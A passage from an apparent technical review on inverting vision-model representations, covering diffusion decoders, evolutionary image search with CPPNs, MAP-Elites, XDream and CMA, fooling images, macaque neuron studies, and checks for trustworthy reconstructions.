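| SwinV2, average | 0.14 | 23% | 47% |

Samples from the full maps of the two newer classifiers also looked closer to the originals, even in colour and fine detail. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the feature spaces. ResNet-50's top prediction matched its prediction for the original image for 77% of the samples made from SwinV2's maps, but only 63% of those made from its own. Its lower score therefore isn't explained by its predictions being harder to match, although the added layers may simply have been worse at decoding its maps.

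They conclude that averaged features are too coarse to study a model's structure. The low cosine similarity is expected, because an average doesn't determine the values at each position. But averaging can't explain the low class agreement. These classifiers compute their class scores from the averaged features, so every exact pre-image of the average must receive the same scores as the original. At least 77% of the samples from averages changed the classifier's first choice, so they can't be exact pre-images, and the sampler must have caused the change. Bordes and colleagues had also used averaged ResNet-50 features and obtained far better matches.

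According to *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), researchers had thought it impractical to decode self-supervised features into pixels, because training encourages invariance to changes such as shifts in colour. Bordes and colleagues' samples, and later Zheng and colleagues' decoders, showed that the features keep much of the information that such invariance would remove.

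Encoders differ in what their individual tokens contain. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a diffusion model that combines DINOv2 tokens for the details at the centre of gaze with tokens from a blurred view of the surroundings. Retraining the model with tokens from CLIP, an encoder that matches images with captions, made the generated surroundings much worse. CLIP's tokens seemed to carry the same limited information however blurred the image was.

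The starting noise of a diffusion decoder can also serve as Rombach and colleagues' v. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses DDIM, a sampler that can run in both directions because it adds no random noise while sampling. Running it backwards from a photograph, with the photograph's representation, gives a noise code. Running it forwards from this code restores the photograph if the representation is unchanged, and shows the effect of an edit, with the noise held fixed, if the representation has been edited.

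*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) steers Stable Diffusion during sampling to reduce the squared distance between the picture's features and the target, without training a decoder. The features closely matched the target for a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP encoder. This guidance normally requires derivatives of the encoder, so it doesn't suit a system that can only be queried.

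### Why samplers look worse on pixel error

In the eight-pixel strip, a valid edge drawn at random had an expected squared error of 1.25, twice the ramp's 0.625. For any sampler, the expected squared error is

variance + ‖m − m′‖² + s²

Here m and the variance are those of the inputs that share the representation, while m′ and s² are the mean and variance of the sampler's draws. A perfect sampler has m′ = m and s² equal to the variance, which gives the factor of two, or a loss of 3 decibels in PSNR. Averaging K independent draws reduces the error to (1 + 1/K) times the variance, so the average of ten strips has an error of 0.6875. Averaging a good sampler's draws therefore gives the low-error answer, but loses sharpness.

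A faulty sampler can have a lower pixel error than a perfect one. If it always returns the strip that is bright from pixel 4, its draws have no variance, and its error is 0.625 + 0.375 = 1.0. This is lower than the perfect sampler's 1.25, even though the faulty sampler never returns the other three positions.

### When the variety misleads

#### Too little variety

Hardly any two photographs have exactly the same representation, so a sampler has to infer which other images would fit a representation from photographs with similar representations. If it memorises its training pairs instead, its samples for those photographs will not vary, even where many different images would fit the representation. Bordes and colleagues drew samples for validation photographs, compared them with the closest training photographs, and found clear differences.

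Settings can also reduce variety. Neukirch and colleagues used guidance, which amplifies the effect of the conditioning at each step and usually makes samples more alike. They set the guidance strength to 1.75 for full maps and 8 for averages because those values gave the best FID. Differences in variety between the two sets of samples could therefore come from the difference in guidance strength.

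A property may also stay the same across samples because everything the sampler can draw has it. FaceNet's samples all show faces because the generator learned only from faces. Glasses that remain in every sample are informative, because the generator can also draw faces without them, as it does for people who don't wear any. In Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder, the decoder has to supply any detail that doesn't fit into 128 numbers, and it supplies the same detail whenever the code is the same.

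#### Variety that comes from the sampler

If a sampler can't decode a property from the representation, that property will vary across samples as if the representation had lost it. Bordes and colleagues found such a case with segmentation masks, which are flat coloured maps that label the parts of a street scene. Their ImageNet decoder reconstructed these masks poorly from DINO features. When they trained a new decoder on masks and left DINO unchanged, the reconstructions became almost exact. The DINO features therefore contained the information the decoder needed, even though DINO hadn't been trained on masks either.

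Some generators add variety by design. IC-GAN learns to turn a representation into any of up to 50 photographs with similar representations, so its samples cover a neighbourhood of representations, not just the inputs that map to a single one. With the same SwAV features, its samples were more varied than those of Bordes and colleagues, and further from the target representation. Treating that extra variety as invariance would overestimate how much image information SwAV discards.

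The risk grows with depth because, as *Generation as Reverse Encoding* points out, a separately trained decoder has to create more of the picture itself when the representation is more abstract. Re-encoding the samples helps to separate variation that the representation allows from variation that the sampler adds. If a red car and a blue car both re-encode to the target, the representation leaves the colour open. If only the red car does, the sampler added the blue itself.

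#### Samples that miss the representation

Even a well-trained sampler usually produces only an approximate pre-image. Each component of a mixture has a width, so a random draw will almost never hit its centre. Invertible networks are continuous, so they can't split one Gaussian into separate groups. If the valid codes form two clusters, a few draws have to fall between them and, like an average of valid codes, may not match the target representation.

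In *Mixture Manifold Networks*, Spell, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared samplers with other inverses on four benchmark problems, allowing each method one attempt per target. They passed each answer through the true forward system and measured the squared error in the output. The problems included a robot arm and a metamaterial, a structure whose eight design values determine 300 measurements.

| Method | Robot arm | Metamaterial |
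|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 0.00441 | 0.00265 |
| Conditional invertible network | 0.00417 | 0.00468 |
| Tandem network | 0.00238 | 0.00136 |
| Several tandem networks, best answer kept | 0.000433 | 0.000350 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.000165 | 0.000266 |
| Gradient descent on the input | 0.000117 | 0.000197 |

On all four problems, every sampler had a larger error than the single tandem network. Each method had only one attempt per target, so the samplers could not use their advantage of offering many candidates. The fourth row shows how much choosing among candidates helps. Spell and colleagues trained several inverses, used a learned forward model to predict the output of each inverse's answer, and kept the answer whose predicted output was closest to the target.

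The genetic algorithm also uses the measured errors to produce new candidates. It mutates the better ones, tests the results and repeats. On the robot arm, it used no derivatives, and its error was about 25 times smaller than the conditional invertible network's. Spell and colleagues warn that methods that refine their answers step by step are often several orders of magnitude slower than samplers.

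## Searching for images with evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm finds an input by trial and error, using only the system's response to each candidate. In Spell and colleagues' comparison, each of the genetic algorithm's candidates had only a few numbers. A photograph has many thousands of numbers, and how the algorithm stores and varies them strongly affects the pictures it finds.

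### The loop and its fitness

Most evolutionary algorithms repeat the same steps:

1. Create a population of candidate images, usually at random.
2. Run the system on each candidate and compute a fitness from its response.
3. Select parents, favouring candidates with high fitness.
4. Make new candidates by changing parents at random (mutation), by combining parts of two parents (recombination), or both.
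5. Return to step 2 until the fitness stops rising or the queries run out.

When the search is for an image that strongly activates a single unit, the fitness is the unit's activation. Bernard and Leprévost (2018), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Network Visualisation*, evolved images this way for features of convolutional networks. They describe the approach as needing more computation than some existing methods but being more widely applicable. When the search is for an image that inverts a representation, the fitness is the negative of the squared re-encoding error, −‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖², which is zero for an exact pre-image and negative for any other image.

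The maximum unit from the earlier examples, which outputs x₁ + |x₂|, shows how the loop works. Suppose the target output is 2 and the first population has three candidates:

| Candidate | Output | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −2.25 |
| (0, −1) | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | −0.64 |

The algorithm keeps the last two candidates, (1, 0.2) and (0, −1), as parents. Taking x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second gives (1, −1), which produces exactly the target output of 2, so the search ends. If the fitness were the output itself, the search would have no such stopping point.

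Recombining good candidates can also produce worse ones. The inputs (0, 2) and (1, −1) both produce 2, but their children (0, −1) and (1, 2) produce 1 and 3. The algorithm measures the children and discards them, whereas an inverse trained with squared error returns averages of inputs without testing them. A single run finds one valid input but does not show how many others exist, since another random start could have ended on the other branch of the V.

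The loop also works on local binary patterns, provided that mutations are large enough to flip some bits.

### Pixels and CPPNs

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) compared two kinds of image genome, lists of pixel values and compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), on the same networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi later called this method genetic programming, although neither kind of genome was a program.

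The pixel genome stores one number per pixel for grey images and three for colour images. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit therefore needs 784 numbers, and a 256 by 256 pixel colour image needs 196,608. The search starts from random noise. At first, each mutation changes about 10% of the numbers, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations.

A CPPN is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it once for every pixel draws the whole image. Each node applies a sine, a Gaussian, a sigmoid or a linear function. A Gaussian of x is the same on both sides of its centre, which makes the image symmetric from left to right, and a sine of y makes it repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, functions and connections. CPPNs start without hidden nodes and gain them over time, so the search tries simple patterns before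 complicated ones.

One mutation of a CPPN can widen every stripe in an image. With the pixel genome, widening a single vertical stripe by one pixel takes 256 matching changes, which random mutation is very unlikely to produce together.

#### MAP-Elites

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which searches for high-scoring images for all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at once, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search would need a separate run for each class. The algorithm keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step, it picks an image from the archive, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the archived image for every class for which it scores higher.

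Suppose a mutated version of the "lizard" champion scores worse for "lizard" than its parent but better for "chain-link fence" than the current fence champion. A search for lizards alone would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it as the new fence champion, from which better fence images can evolve. Each query therefore contributes to 1,000 searches. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time did not change their results, so the main advantage of searching for all classes together is that it saves computation.

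#### Confidence with each genome

An image's fitness was the network's confidence, meaning the softmax probability of the class. The digit experiments used LeNet, a small network trained on the MNIST collection, and the photograph experiments used the Caffe version of AlexNet.

| Network | Genome | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
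| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the evolved images showed nothing a person would identify. The pixel genome produced images that look like television static, and CPPNs produced bold, regular patterns. The team judged recognisability by eye rather than with a recognition test like that of Feather and colleagues. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs it classified correctly and 60.3% on all validation photographs, so high confidence doesn't distinguish an evolved pattern from a photograph.

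On AlexNet, the pixel genome did reach at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Its low median confidence may be partly due to the mutation schedule. After 20 halvings, a mutation rate of 10% falls to about one in ten million, or an average of 0.02 changed numbers per image. If the schedule ran as described, most new candidates in the last few thousand generations were exact copies of their parents, so the pixel search did not fully benefit from having four times as many generations as the CPPN search.

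CPPNs can produce images of recognisable objects. On the website Picbreeder, people evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, and some of the results look like familiar things to both people and AlexNet. But a fitness based on class confidence did not require the images to be recognisable to people.

### What a high-scoring image reveals about a class

In many CPPN images, a viewer who knows the label can find a feature typical of the class. The "starfish" image combines orange with the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the fitness function rewards features that distinguish one class from the others, not every feature of the object. Red stitching is rare outside baseballs, so the search can raise the score without drawing a ball.

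They tested whether repetition within an image raises the network's confidence. Many images repeat the same element, but this could just be a tendency of CPPNs. Removing some of the copies by hand lowered the confidence slightly in many cases, so the repetition did contribute to the score. They take this as a sign that the network relies more on small and medium-sized features than on the overall arrangement of an object. The test supports this for the evolved images, but it is weaker evidence about photographs, where the network may use arrangement whenever it is available.

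Separate runs often found different patterns for the same class. In one run, a single type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and in another run a different type did. Images within a run look alike partly because they share ancestors in the archive. The differences between runs, however, show that several distinct patterns can score highly for the same class, which a single evolved image per class would not reveal.

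Confidence also depends on the competing classes. If a pattern raises the raw scores of two dog breeds to the same level, neither breed can exceed 50%. The search did badly on dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many kinds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because an image must score highly for one breed but not for similar breeds. They also suggest that training on many dog and cat photographs made the network harder to fool on those classes. Using raw class scores as the fitness, as Qin and colleagues advise, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

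#### Do the images work on other networks?

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and then classified them with another. If the images exploited only accidental details of the first network's weights, the second network should not assign them to the same classes.

| Pair of networks | Same first choice | Same first choice, both above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Two AlexNets with different starting weights | 64.4% | 6.1% |
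| Two LeNets with different starting weights | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Images evolved on GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 20.7% | – |
| Images evolved on AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 17.3% | – |

With 1,000 classes, networks would agree by chance about 0.1% of the time, so many of the patterns reflect something shared by networks trained on the same photographs. But where two AlexNets agreed, the one used to evolve the image was more confident in 96.6% of cases, so each search had also adapted its images to the network it was querying.

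Averaging the confidence of three networks did not prevent the effect. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

#### Retraining on the evolved images

Nguyen and colleagues then added an extra class to the training data, filled it with images that had fooled the first network, and trained a new one. With digits, 15 rounds of this did not help, and the network's median confidence in newly evolved images was still 99.15% in the last round. With AlexNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class in the AlexNet experiment had about seven times as many images as an ordinary ImageNet class.

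A further test suggests that the fall occurred because the retrained AlexNet had learned to detect the style of CPPN images. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the extra class, although it had never trained on Picbreeder images and people could recognise what they showed. Its error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned better what the objects look like, and it doesn't show how the network would respond to images evolved with another genome.

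#### Why such images exist

A classifier learns p(class | image), the probability of each class given an image, but not p(image), the probability of encountering that image. Training fixes the class boundaries near real photographs, but each class can also include enormous regions that contain no photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that their searches end up in these regions. Lu and colleagues' impossible iris flowers are a small example of the same effect.

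Such images can also be found without evolution. Nguyen and colleagues produced some by gradient ascent, and these looked different from both kinds of evolved image. In *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues worked backwards through small digit classifiers with one, two or six layers. Their method undoes the softmax and each activation function, applies the pseudo-inverse of each weight matrix, much as Rossen did, and adds random null-space vectors. It needs the weights but no derivatives. The networks assigned the resulting images a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit. Images from the one-layer network somewhat resembled digits, while those from the deeper networks looked random, which must be partly due to the added null-space noise. A second method in the same paper uses gradients of the network with respect to the image.

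The evolved images show that certain patterns are enough to produce a high class score, but not that the network uses these patterns to classify photographs or that a typical image with that score resembles the evolved ones.

### Programs that draw images

Genetic programming evolves programs, usually stored as trees. For an image, the program computes a pixel's brightness or colour from its coordinates, as a CPPN does. The tree below multiplies y by the remainder when x is divided by 2:

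```
        ×
       / \
     mod   y
     / \
    x   2
```

With x counting columns and y running from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, it draws vertical stripes that become brighter further down:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One small edit to a program can change the whole picture consistently. For example, a mutation might replace the multiplication with a maximum. The top row then becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the bottom row 1, 1, 1, 1, so the bright stripes merge into a white band. Recombination swaps a branch with one from another program. Replacing the leaf y with a branch that computes the distance from the centre makes the stripes brighten towards the edges instead.

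A CPPN could compute similar pictures. Each of its nodes adds up weighted inputs and can pass its result to several other nodes, whereas a branch of a tree passes its result to one place. A CPPN's pattern is also easy to adjust gradually by making small changes to its weights. Programs can include operations that CPPNs normally lack, such as memory and conditional jumps. CPPNs and programs can both draw the same image at any resolution.

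#### Matching a target's features

In *Deep Learning Concepts for Evolutionary Art*, Tanjil (2018) used genetic programming for something close to inversion. He ran a target image through the trained network VGG-19 and evolved textures whose features resembled the target's. The targets included simple images such as a red circle and stripes.

Tanjil's first attempt with the circle ended in a population of almost white images. The circle's feature maps varied widely in strength, and some were inactive. He then reduced the number of values to compare and selected the feature maps that seemed most relevant to the target. The resulting textures shared characteristics with the original image. He also used the network's class scores as a target, and the evolved images reached high confidence for some classes. A small network with fixed, untrained filters was much less useful as a guide.

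Selecting feature maps makes the search easier because more images match a target with fewer maps. But a texture that matches only the selected maps is a pre-image of those maps, not of the whole layer, so the characteristics that such textures share are evidence about the selected maps.

#### How the program language affects the picture

In *Adversarial evolution and deep learning*, Blair evolved programs against a critic, a small convolutional network trained to tell real photographs of a landmark from evolved images. Each round searched for an image that the critic classified as real, with a limit of 200,000 attempts. Blair then added the winning image to the set of fakes and trained a new critic. A series of 600 or 1,000 rounds took about two weeks on one processor.

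Some images show which features were sufficient for the critic. One image for the Eiffel Tower contained the landscape without the tower, and another for Notre Dame kept the circular window motif but little else of the building. Blair explains that such critics add up evidence from separate features, so a lot of one feature can make up for the absence of another.

Other properties came from the search. The algorithm favoured short programs, and a short program can produce endless detail by repeating a pattern within itself, which is why many of the images are fractals. The preference for short programs could produce fractals as long as the critic didn't reject them, so the images don't show that the critic responds to fractals.

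### Evolving the input of an image generator

XDream's genome is a code of 4,096 numbers that serves as the input to an image generator. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained this generator to turn AlexNet's FC6 representation back into a natural-looking picture. The algorithm changes the numbers, the generator produces the corresponding images, and the system under study responds to them.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, describe the genetic algorithm in detail. Each generation has 20 codes. If yᵢ is the response to image i, the probability of choosing its code as a parent is proportional to

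exp(s (yᵢ − y_min) / spread of the responses)

where s, the selectivity, is normally 2. With three responses of 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm chooses the strongest image for roughly nine parents in ten. Responses of 10, 20 and 30 lead to the same probabilities, so the rule works whatever the units of measurement. Each new code takes about half its numbers from each of two parents, and a random half of the numbers then receives a small Gaussian change.

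Xiao and Kreiman varied these settings and found that most had little effect. Recombination was not essential, but the search did badly without selection or without mutation.

#### Tests on network units

With network units in place of neurons, Xiao and Kreiman could compare evolved images with a very large set of photographs. The tests in Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, allowed 10,000 image presentations, usually 500 generations of 20 images. One test used AlexNet's "goldfish" unit:

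| Images | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random ImageNet photographs | 30.67 |
| All 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs | 40.55 |
| XDream, 10,000 presentations | 72.42 |

They repeated this with 100 units in each of four layers of several networks. In all the layers except early ones in two Inception networks, the evolved images typically produced higher activations than any ImageNet photograph. The generator also worked on a network trained on photographs of places, so it did not need to be trained on the same images as the system under study.

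A higher activation doesn't make the picture a better example of the object. The image evolved for a "loudspeaker" unit had loudspeaker-like features but did not show a realistic loudspeaker. The natural-looking textures come from the generator, and fitness depends only on the activation.

Across ten random starts, the final activation varied by less than 10% (standard deviation), but the images differed in detail. Xiao and Kreiman also tested codes on the straight line between two of the resulting codes. In FC6 and FC8, codes near the middle produced weaker responses than either end, so the high-scoring codes for these units don't form a convex set.

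XDream maximised activation in these tests, but it can also invert features. In one demonstration, the fitness measured how closely a candidate's pool5 features matched those of a chosen photograph. Within 10,000 presentations, the search found images close to the photograph. Xiao and Kreiman also encoded the photographs directly into the generator's input, which helps to distinguish failures of the search from limits of the generator. The task suited XDream because its generator learned to invert FC6, the layer just after pool5 in AlexNet, so the demonstration is less informative about matching features from an unrelated system.

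#### Recordings from macaques

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran the search on neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. They showed the monkeys images and used how often the neurons fired as the fitness. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Neurons also tended to respond more strongly to new images that more closely resembled the evolved ones. This second finding is better evidence that the evolved images capture something general about a neuron, because the new images played no part in the search.

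The method avoids the older practice of choosing test images by guesswork. Margaret Livingstone, one of the researchers, called it "a totally unbiased way of asking the cell what it really wants" in *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* (Medical Xpress, 2019). But the generator introduces some bias, because the neurons could respond only to images it produced, and it had learned from ImageNet photographs and AlexNet's features. The generator's flexibility reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* argues that this generator is more flexible than most, because codes unlike any in its training can produce shapes and textures that resemble no particular object.

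A single evolved image can also oversimplify what a neuron responds to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. The same neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These images may share a smaller feature that people don't notice when they look at whole objects, and an evolved image might isolate it. But if the neuron responds to several unrelated features, a search that converges on one of them would miss the rest. Repeating the search from different starting points partly solves this problem.

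#### Choosing the optimiser

A recording session allows only about 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations, which take 20 to 40 minutes. That is too few to vary each of the 4,096 numbers in a code separately, so Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, looked for an optimiser that makes better use of the presentations.

One study ran 12 gradient-free methods for 3,000 evaluations each on units of AlexNet and a ResNet-50. It scored each result by dividing the activation by the highest that any method had reached for that unit. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) had the highest average score, 0.699, compared with 0.139 for random search.

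CMA draws each generation of codes from a distribution with a centre, a step size and a shape, instead of crossing pairs of parents. It ranks the codes by the responses to their images and moves the centre towards a weighted average of the best ones. It also adapts the step size to its recent progress and stretches the distribution in directions that have worked well. Swapping numbers between parents, as a genetic algorithm does, works best if each number affects the response separately, but in an image generator the effect of one number depends on the others.

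A second comparison used 70 AlexNet units, three noise levels and a genetic algorithm with the settings of earlier XDream experiments:

| Optimiser | Average normalised activation | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.333 | 16.6 s |
| CMA | 0.547 | 97.0 s |
| Cholesky CMA | 0.556 | 42.4 s |
| Diagonal CMA | 0.563 | 6.6 s |
| SphereCMA | 0.596 | 25.4 s |

The Cholesky and diagonal versions use less computation to handle the cloud's shape. The three CMA versions in the middle of the table did not differ statistically significantly from one another, but all three clearly beat the genetic algorithm.

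Despite its name, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) hardly changed the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the search cloud, at its usual settings. In 4,096 dimensions, this matrix contains more than eight million independent numbers, too many to determine from 3,000 responses. Wang and Ponce attribute the method's success to local search in informative directions and to steps that become smaller over time. They built these ideas into SphereCMA, which did best without noise but had no consistent advantage with it.

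They then compared Cholesky CMA with the genetic algorithm in two monkeys. In 12 of the 14 experiments, at least one method raised the neuron's firing rate significantly. Across these 12, the final normalised firing rate averaged 0.908 with CMA, 44% higher than the 0.628 with the genetic algorithm. Leaving out the other two experiments raises both averages but probably has little effect on the comparison, because neither method worked in them.

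Xiao and Kreiman had concluded from their tests that XDream's performance was close to the best achievable by small adjustments. The two results are compatible, because a search can be insensitive to its settings and still perform much worse than another algorithm. Xiao and Kreiman had tuned the genetic algorithm and compared it with two methods that estimate a gradient from responses, but they had not tested CMA.

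### Cost, noise and the bias of each genome

The number of queries matters most when each one takes time or money. A complete XDream run of 10,000 presentations uses less than a tenth of the 154,587 queries needed to estimate the gradient for a single step on AlexNet's pixels. XDream needs fewer queries because it searches a much smaller space, in which most changes look somewhat like changes to a natural image.

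| Genome | What the search varies | Reported effort | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image | 20,000 generations (Nguyen and colleagues) | Static |
| CPPN | A small network that grows | 5,000 generations (Nguyen and colleagues) | Symmetry and repetition |
| Program | A tree or list of instructions | Up to 200,000 images per round (Blair) | Flat shapes, stripes, fractals |
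| Generator code | 4,096 numbers | 3,000 to 10,000 images (Wang and Ponce; Xiao and Kreiman) | Natural textures and parts of objects |

The efforts in this table can't be used to rank the genomes, because the studies had different goals and systems. Xiao and Kreiman's 2019 tests give a fairer comparison between pixels and generator codes, because they used the same kind of search and the same number of presentations for both. Pixels did badly for most layers of AlexNet but as well as the generators for units in CONV2. Those units respond to simple patterns in a small part of the image, so a search can find a good pattern without a generator. For such units, the pixel genome avoids the generator's bias with little loss in performance.

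The greedy triangle search on HOG features used yet another genome, a growing list of triangles. It needed days for one picture.

#### Searching with noisy responses

A neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, so a search can select an image because noise raised its measured response. Suppose 20 images have the same true response and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that response. The highest of the 20 measurements will on average be about 37% too high. An algorithm that stores this value and never repeats the measurement, as MAP-Elites does in its simplest form, may keep the image long after better ones have appeared. CMA reduces the problem by averaging the codes of several high-scoring images.

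In Wang and Ponce's simulations, noise lowered every method's results and narrowed CMA's lead. CMA's average score was 196% of the genetic algorithm's without noise and 146% at the highest noise level. Xiao and Kreiman tested noise that imitated the random firing of neurons. Even when a good image produced only about five spikes, XDream found images that activated around half the units in three of the four layers tested more strongly than any ImageNet photograph did, though it did much worse in the fourth layer, FC8. The method that estimated a gradient from small differences was the most sensitive to noise.

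#### The picture and the genome

In evolutionary search, the genome is the image prior. AlexNet gave high confidence to images of static, to regular patterns, and to pictures from a trained generator, and in each case the image's appearance depended on the genome as much as on the network. A user of a gradient method can weaken the prior by reducing the weight of a penalty, but a genome's prior is harder to weaken because an image the genome can't express never enters the population.

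This matters most when the generator was trained on the kind of image that researchers hope to find. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* used XDream, with a generator trained on natural photographs, to visualise units in networks with random weights. These networks can't have learned what faces or textures look like, but the generator's training photographs contain both. The study also estimated each unit's preferred pattern without a generator, by adding up thousands of random Gaussian blobs, each weighted by the unit's response. A shape that appears in both the XDream image and this estimate can't be due to the generator alone.

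## How to check an inversion

A viewer usually can't tell which parts of a reconstructed picture come from the representation and which from the image prior, so a useful check is one that a bad inversion would probably fail. Realism is a poor check. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with a modern generator that produces a realistic picture 95% of the time when its input carries information about the target, and 90% of the time when it doesn't. The ratio is only 1.06, so a realistic picture is weak evidence that the input carried information about the target. If the test is instead to pick the original photograph out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90.

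### Six checks, in order

1. Re-encode the picture and measure its distance from the target representation. A small distance means that the picture is a near pre-image, not that it looks like the original photograph.
2. Divide this distance by the average distance between the representations of unrelated photographs. At 100%, the picture matches the target no better than a random photograph would. The raw number can mislead: a cosine similarity of 0.90 sounds high but means little if unrelated photographs average 0.88. Shifting the original photograph by one pixel and re-encoding it gives another useful reference, the error caused by a change that viewers would hardly notice.
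3. Repeat the inversion with new random seeds, and retrain any learned inverse on different photographs. Details that change between runs are details that the representation leaves open or that the method failed to extract. Details that stay the same may still come from a prior that all the runs share.
4. Give the method features that belong to another photograph. The picture should now match that photograph, and its score against the original should fall sharply. Then shuffle each feature separately across photographs. This also destroys the normal combinations of features, so the pictures show what the prior produces with little guidance.
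5. Try images unlike the training set, such as new kinds of object, objects in unusual colours and plain geometric shapes. If a plain circle comes back as a realistic clock, the prior has overridden the features.
6. Re-encode the picture and the original photograph with a second network, preferably one with a different design and different training data. If the two are close there as well, the match doesn't depend on quirks of the first network. If they are far apart, the picture may exploit such quirks, or the first network may really ignore a difference that the second one records.

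With brain recordings from a finished experiment, re-encoding requires a model that predicts brain responses from images. That model's mistakes can make a wrong picture seem right, as happened with tandem networks. When features are predicted from brain activity, there may also be no image that produces exactly those features, in which case the re-encoding error can't reach zero, however good the method is.

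### Reading the picture and the error together

| Picture | Re-encoding error | Usual explanation | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | High | The method averaged several possible images | The decoder is too weak, although the features determine the detail |
| Blurred | Low | The representation records little fine detail | The distance gives too little weight to the features that record it |
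| Sharp | High | The prior invented detail | The picture is nearly right, but the features are noisy or react strongly to tiny changes |
| Noise | Low | The search found an input outside natural images | The original itself looks like noise, as gravel does |
| Sharp, varied between samples | Low | The representation leaves the varying properties open | Later layers amplify the small differences that remain |

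If the average of a sampler's draws looks like the blurred picture, averaging is the likely cause of the blur. The autoencoder control can reveal a weak decoder.

*Readout Representation* (2025) gives an example of a correct picture whose features don't match the target. It describes perturbing features of the network VGG19, often severely, and reconstructing pictures from them. Pictures reconstructed from early and middle layers remained faithful to the original photographs, so their features must have been far from the perturbed targets.

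If an inversion returns noise with a low error, natural-looking images may still match the representation equally well, and a search with a stronger prior might find them. When an inversion returns varied samples, comparing their outputs at later layers shows whether the network processes them similarly. If their class scores differ widely, small differences in the representation still affect the network's output.

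A low error doesn't rule out invented detail either. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses "hallucination" for meaningful-looking content that a method adds without support from the measurement, and distinguishes it from ordinary blur. Some hallucinations are visible artefacts, while others look plausible and can be detected only by comparing the result with the original. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives examples from super-resolution, which enlarges a small image. The enlarged images were consistent with the small ones but still contained hallucinations.

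### An example in which the two errors disagree

In this example with invented numbers, the original is a strip of six pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Its representation is (0.5, 1), the average brightness and the average difference between neighbouring pixels. One method returns a plain grey strip, and another returns stripes that are in the wrong position and have slightly too little contrast. Unrelated strips are on average 1.5 apart in pixels and 0.5 apart in the representation.

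| | Grey strip | Shifted stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Representation | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Pixel distance from the original | 1.22 (82%) | 2.20 (147%) |
| Re-encoding error | 1.0 (200%) | 0.2 (40%) |

The percentages are shares of the distance between unrelated strips. The grey strip is closer to the original pixel values, but its representation is further from the target than a typical unrelated strip's. The shifted stripes show that the representation recorded strong contrast between neighbours. Their position does not come from the representation, which is the same whether the stripes start dark or bright. A second encoder that records the first pixel would reveal the shift, because that pixel is 0 in the original and 0.9 in the reconstruction.

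### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Some of the best evidence that pictures can mislead comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. To reconstruct what a person saw, a translator predicts image features from the voxels and a generator turns them into a picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined two such systems in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024): StableDiffusionReconstruction, by Takagi and Nishimoto, and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both use CLIP features and a diffusion model, and had produced impressive pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large collection of fMRI responses to everyday photographs.

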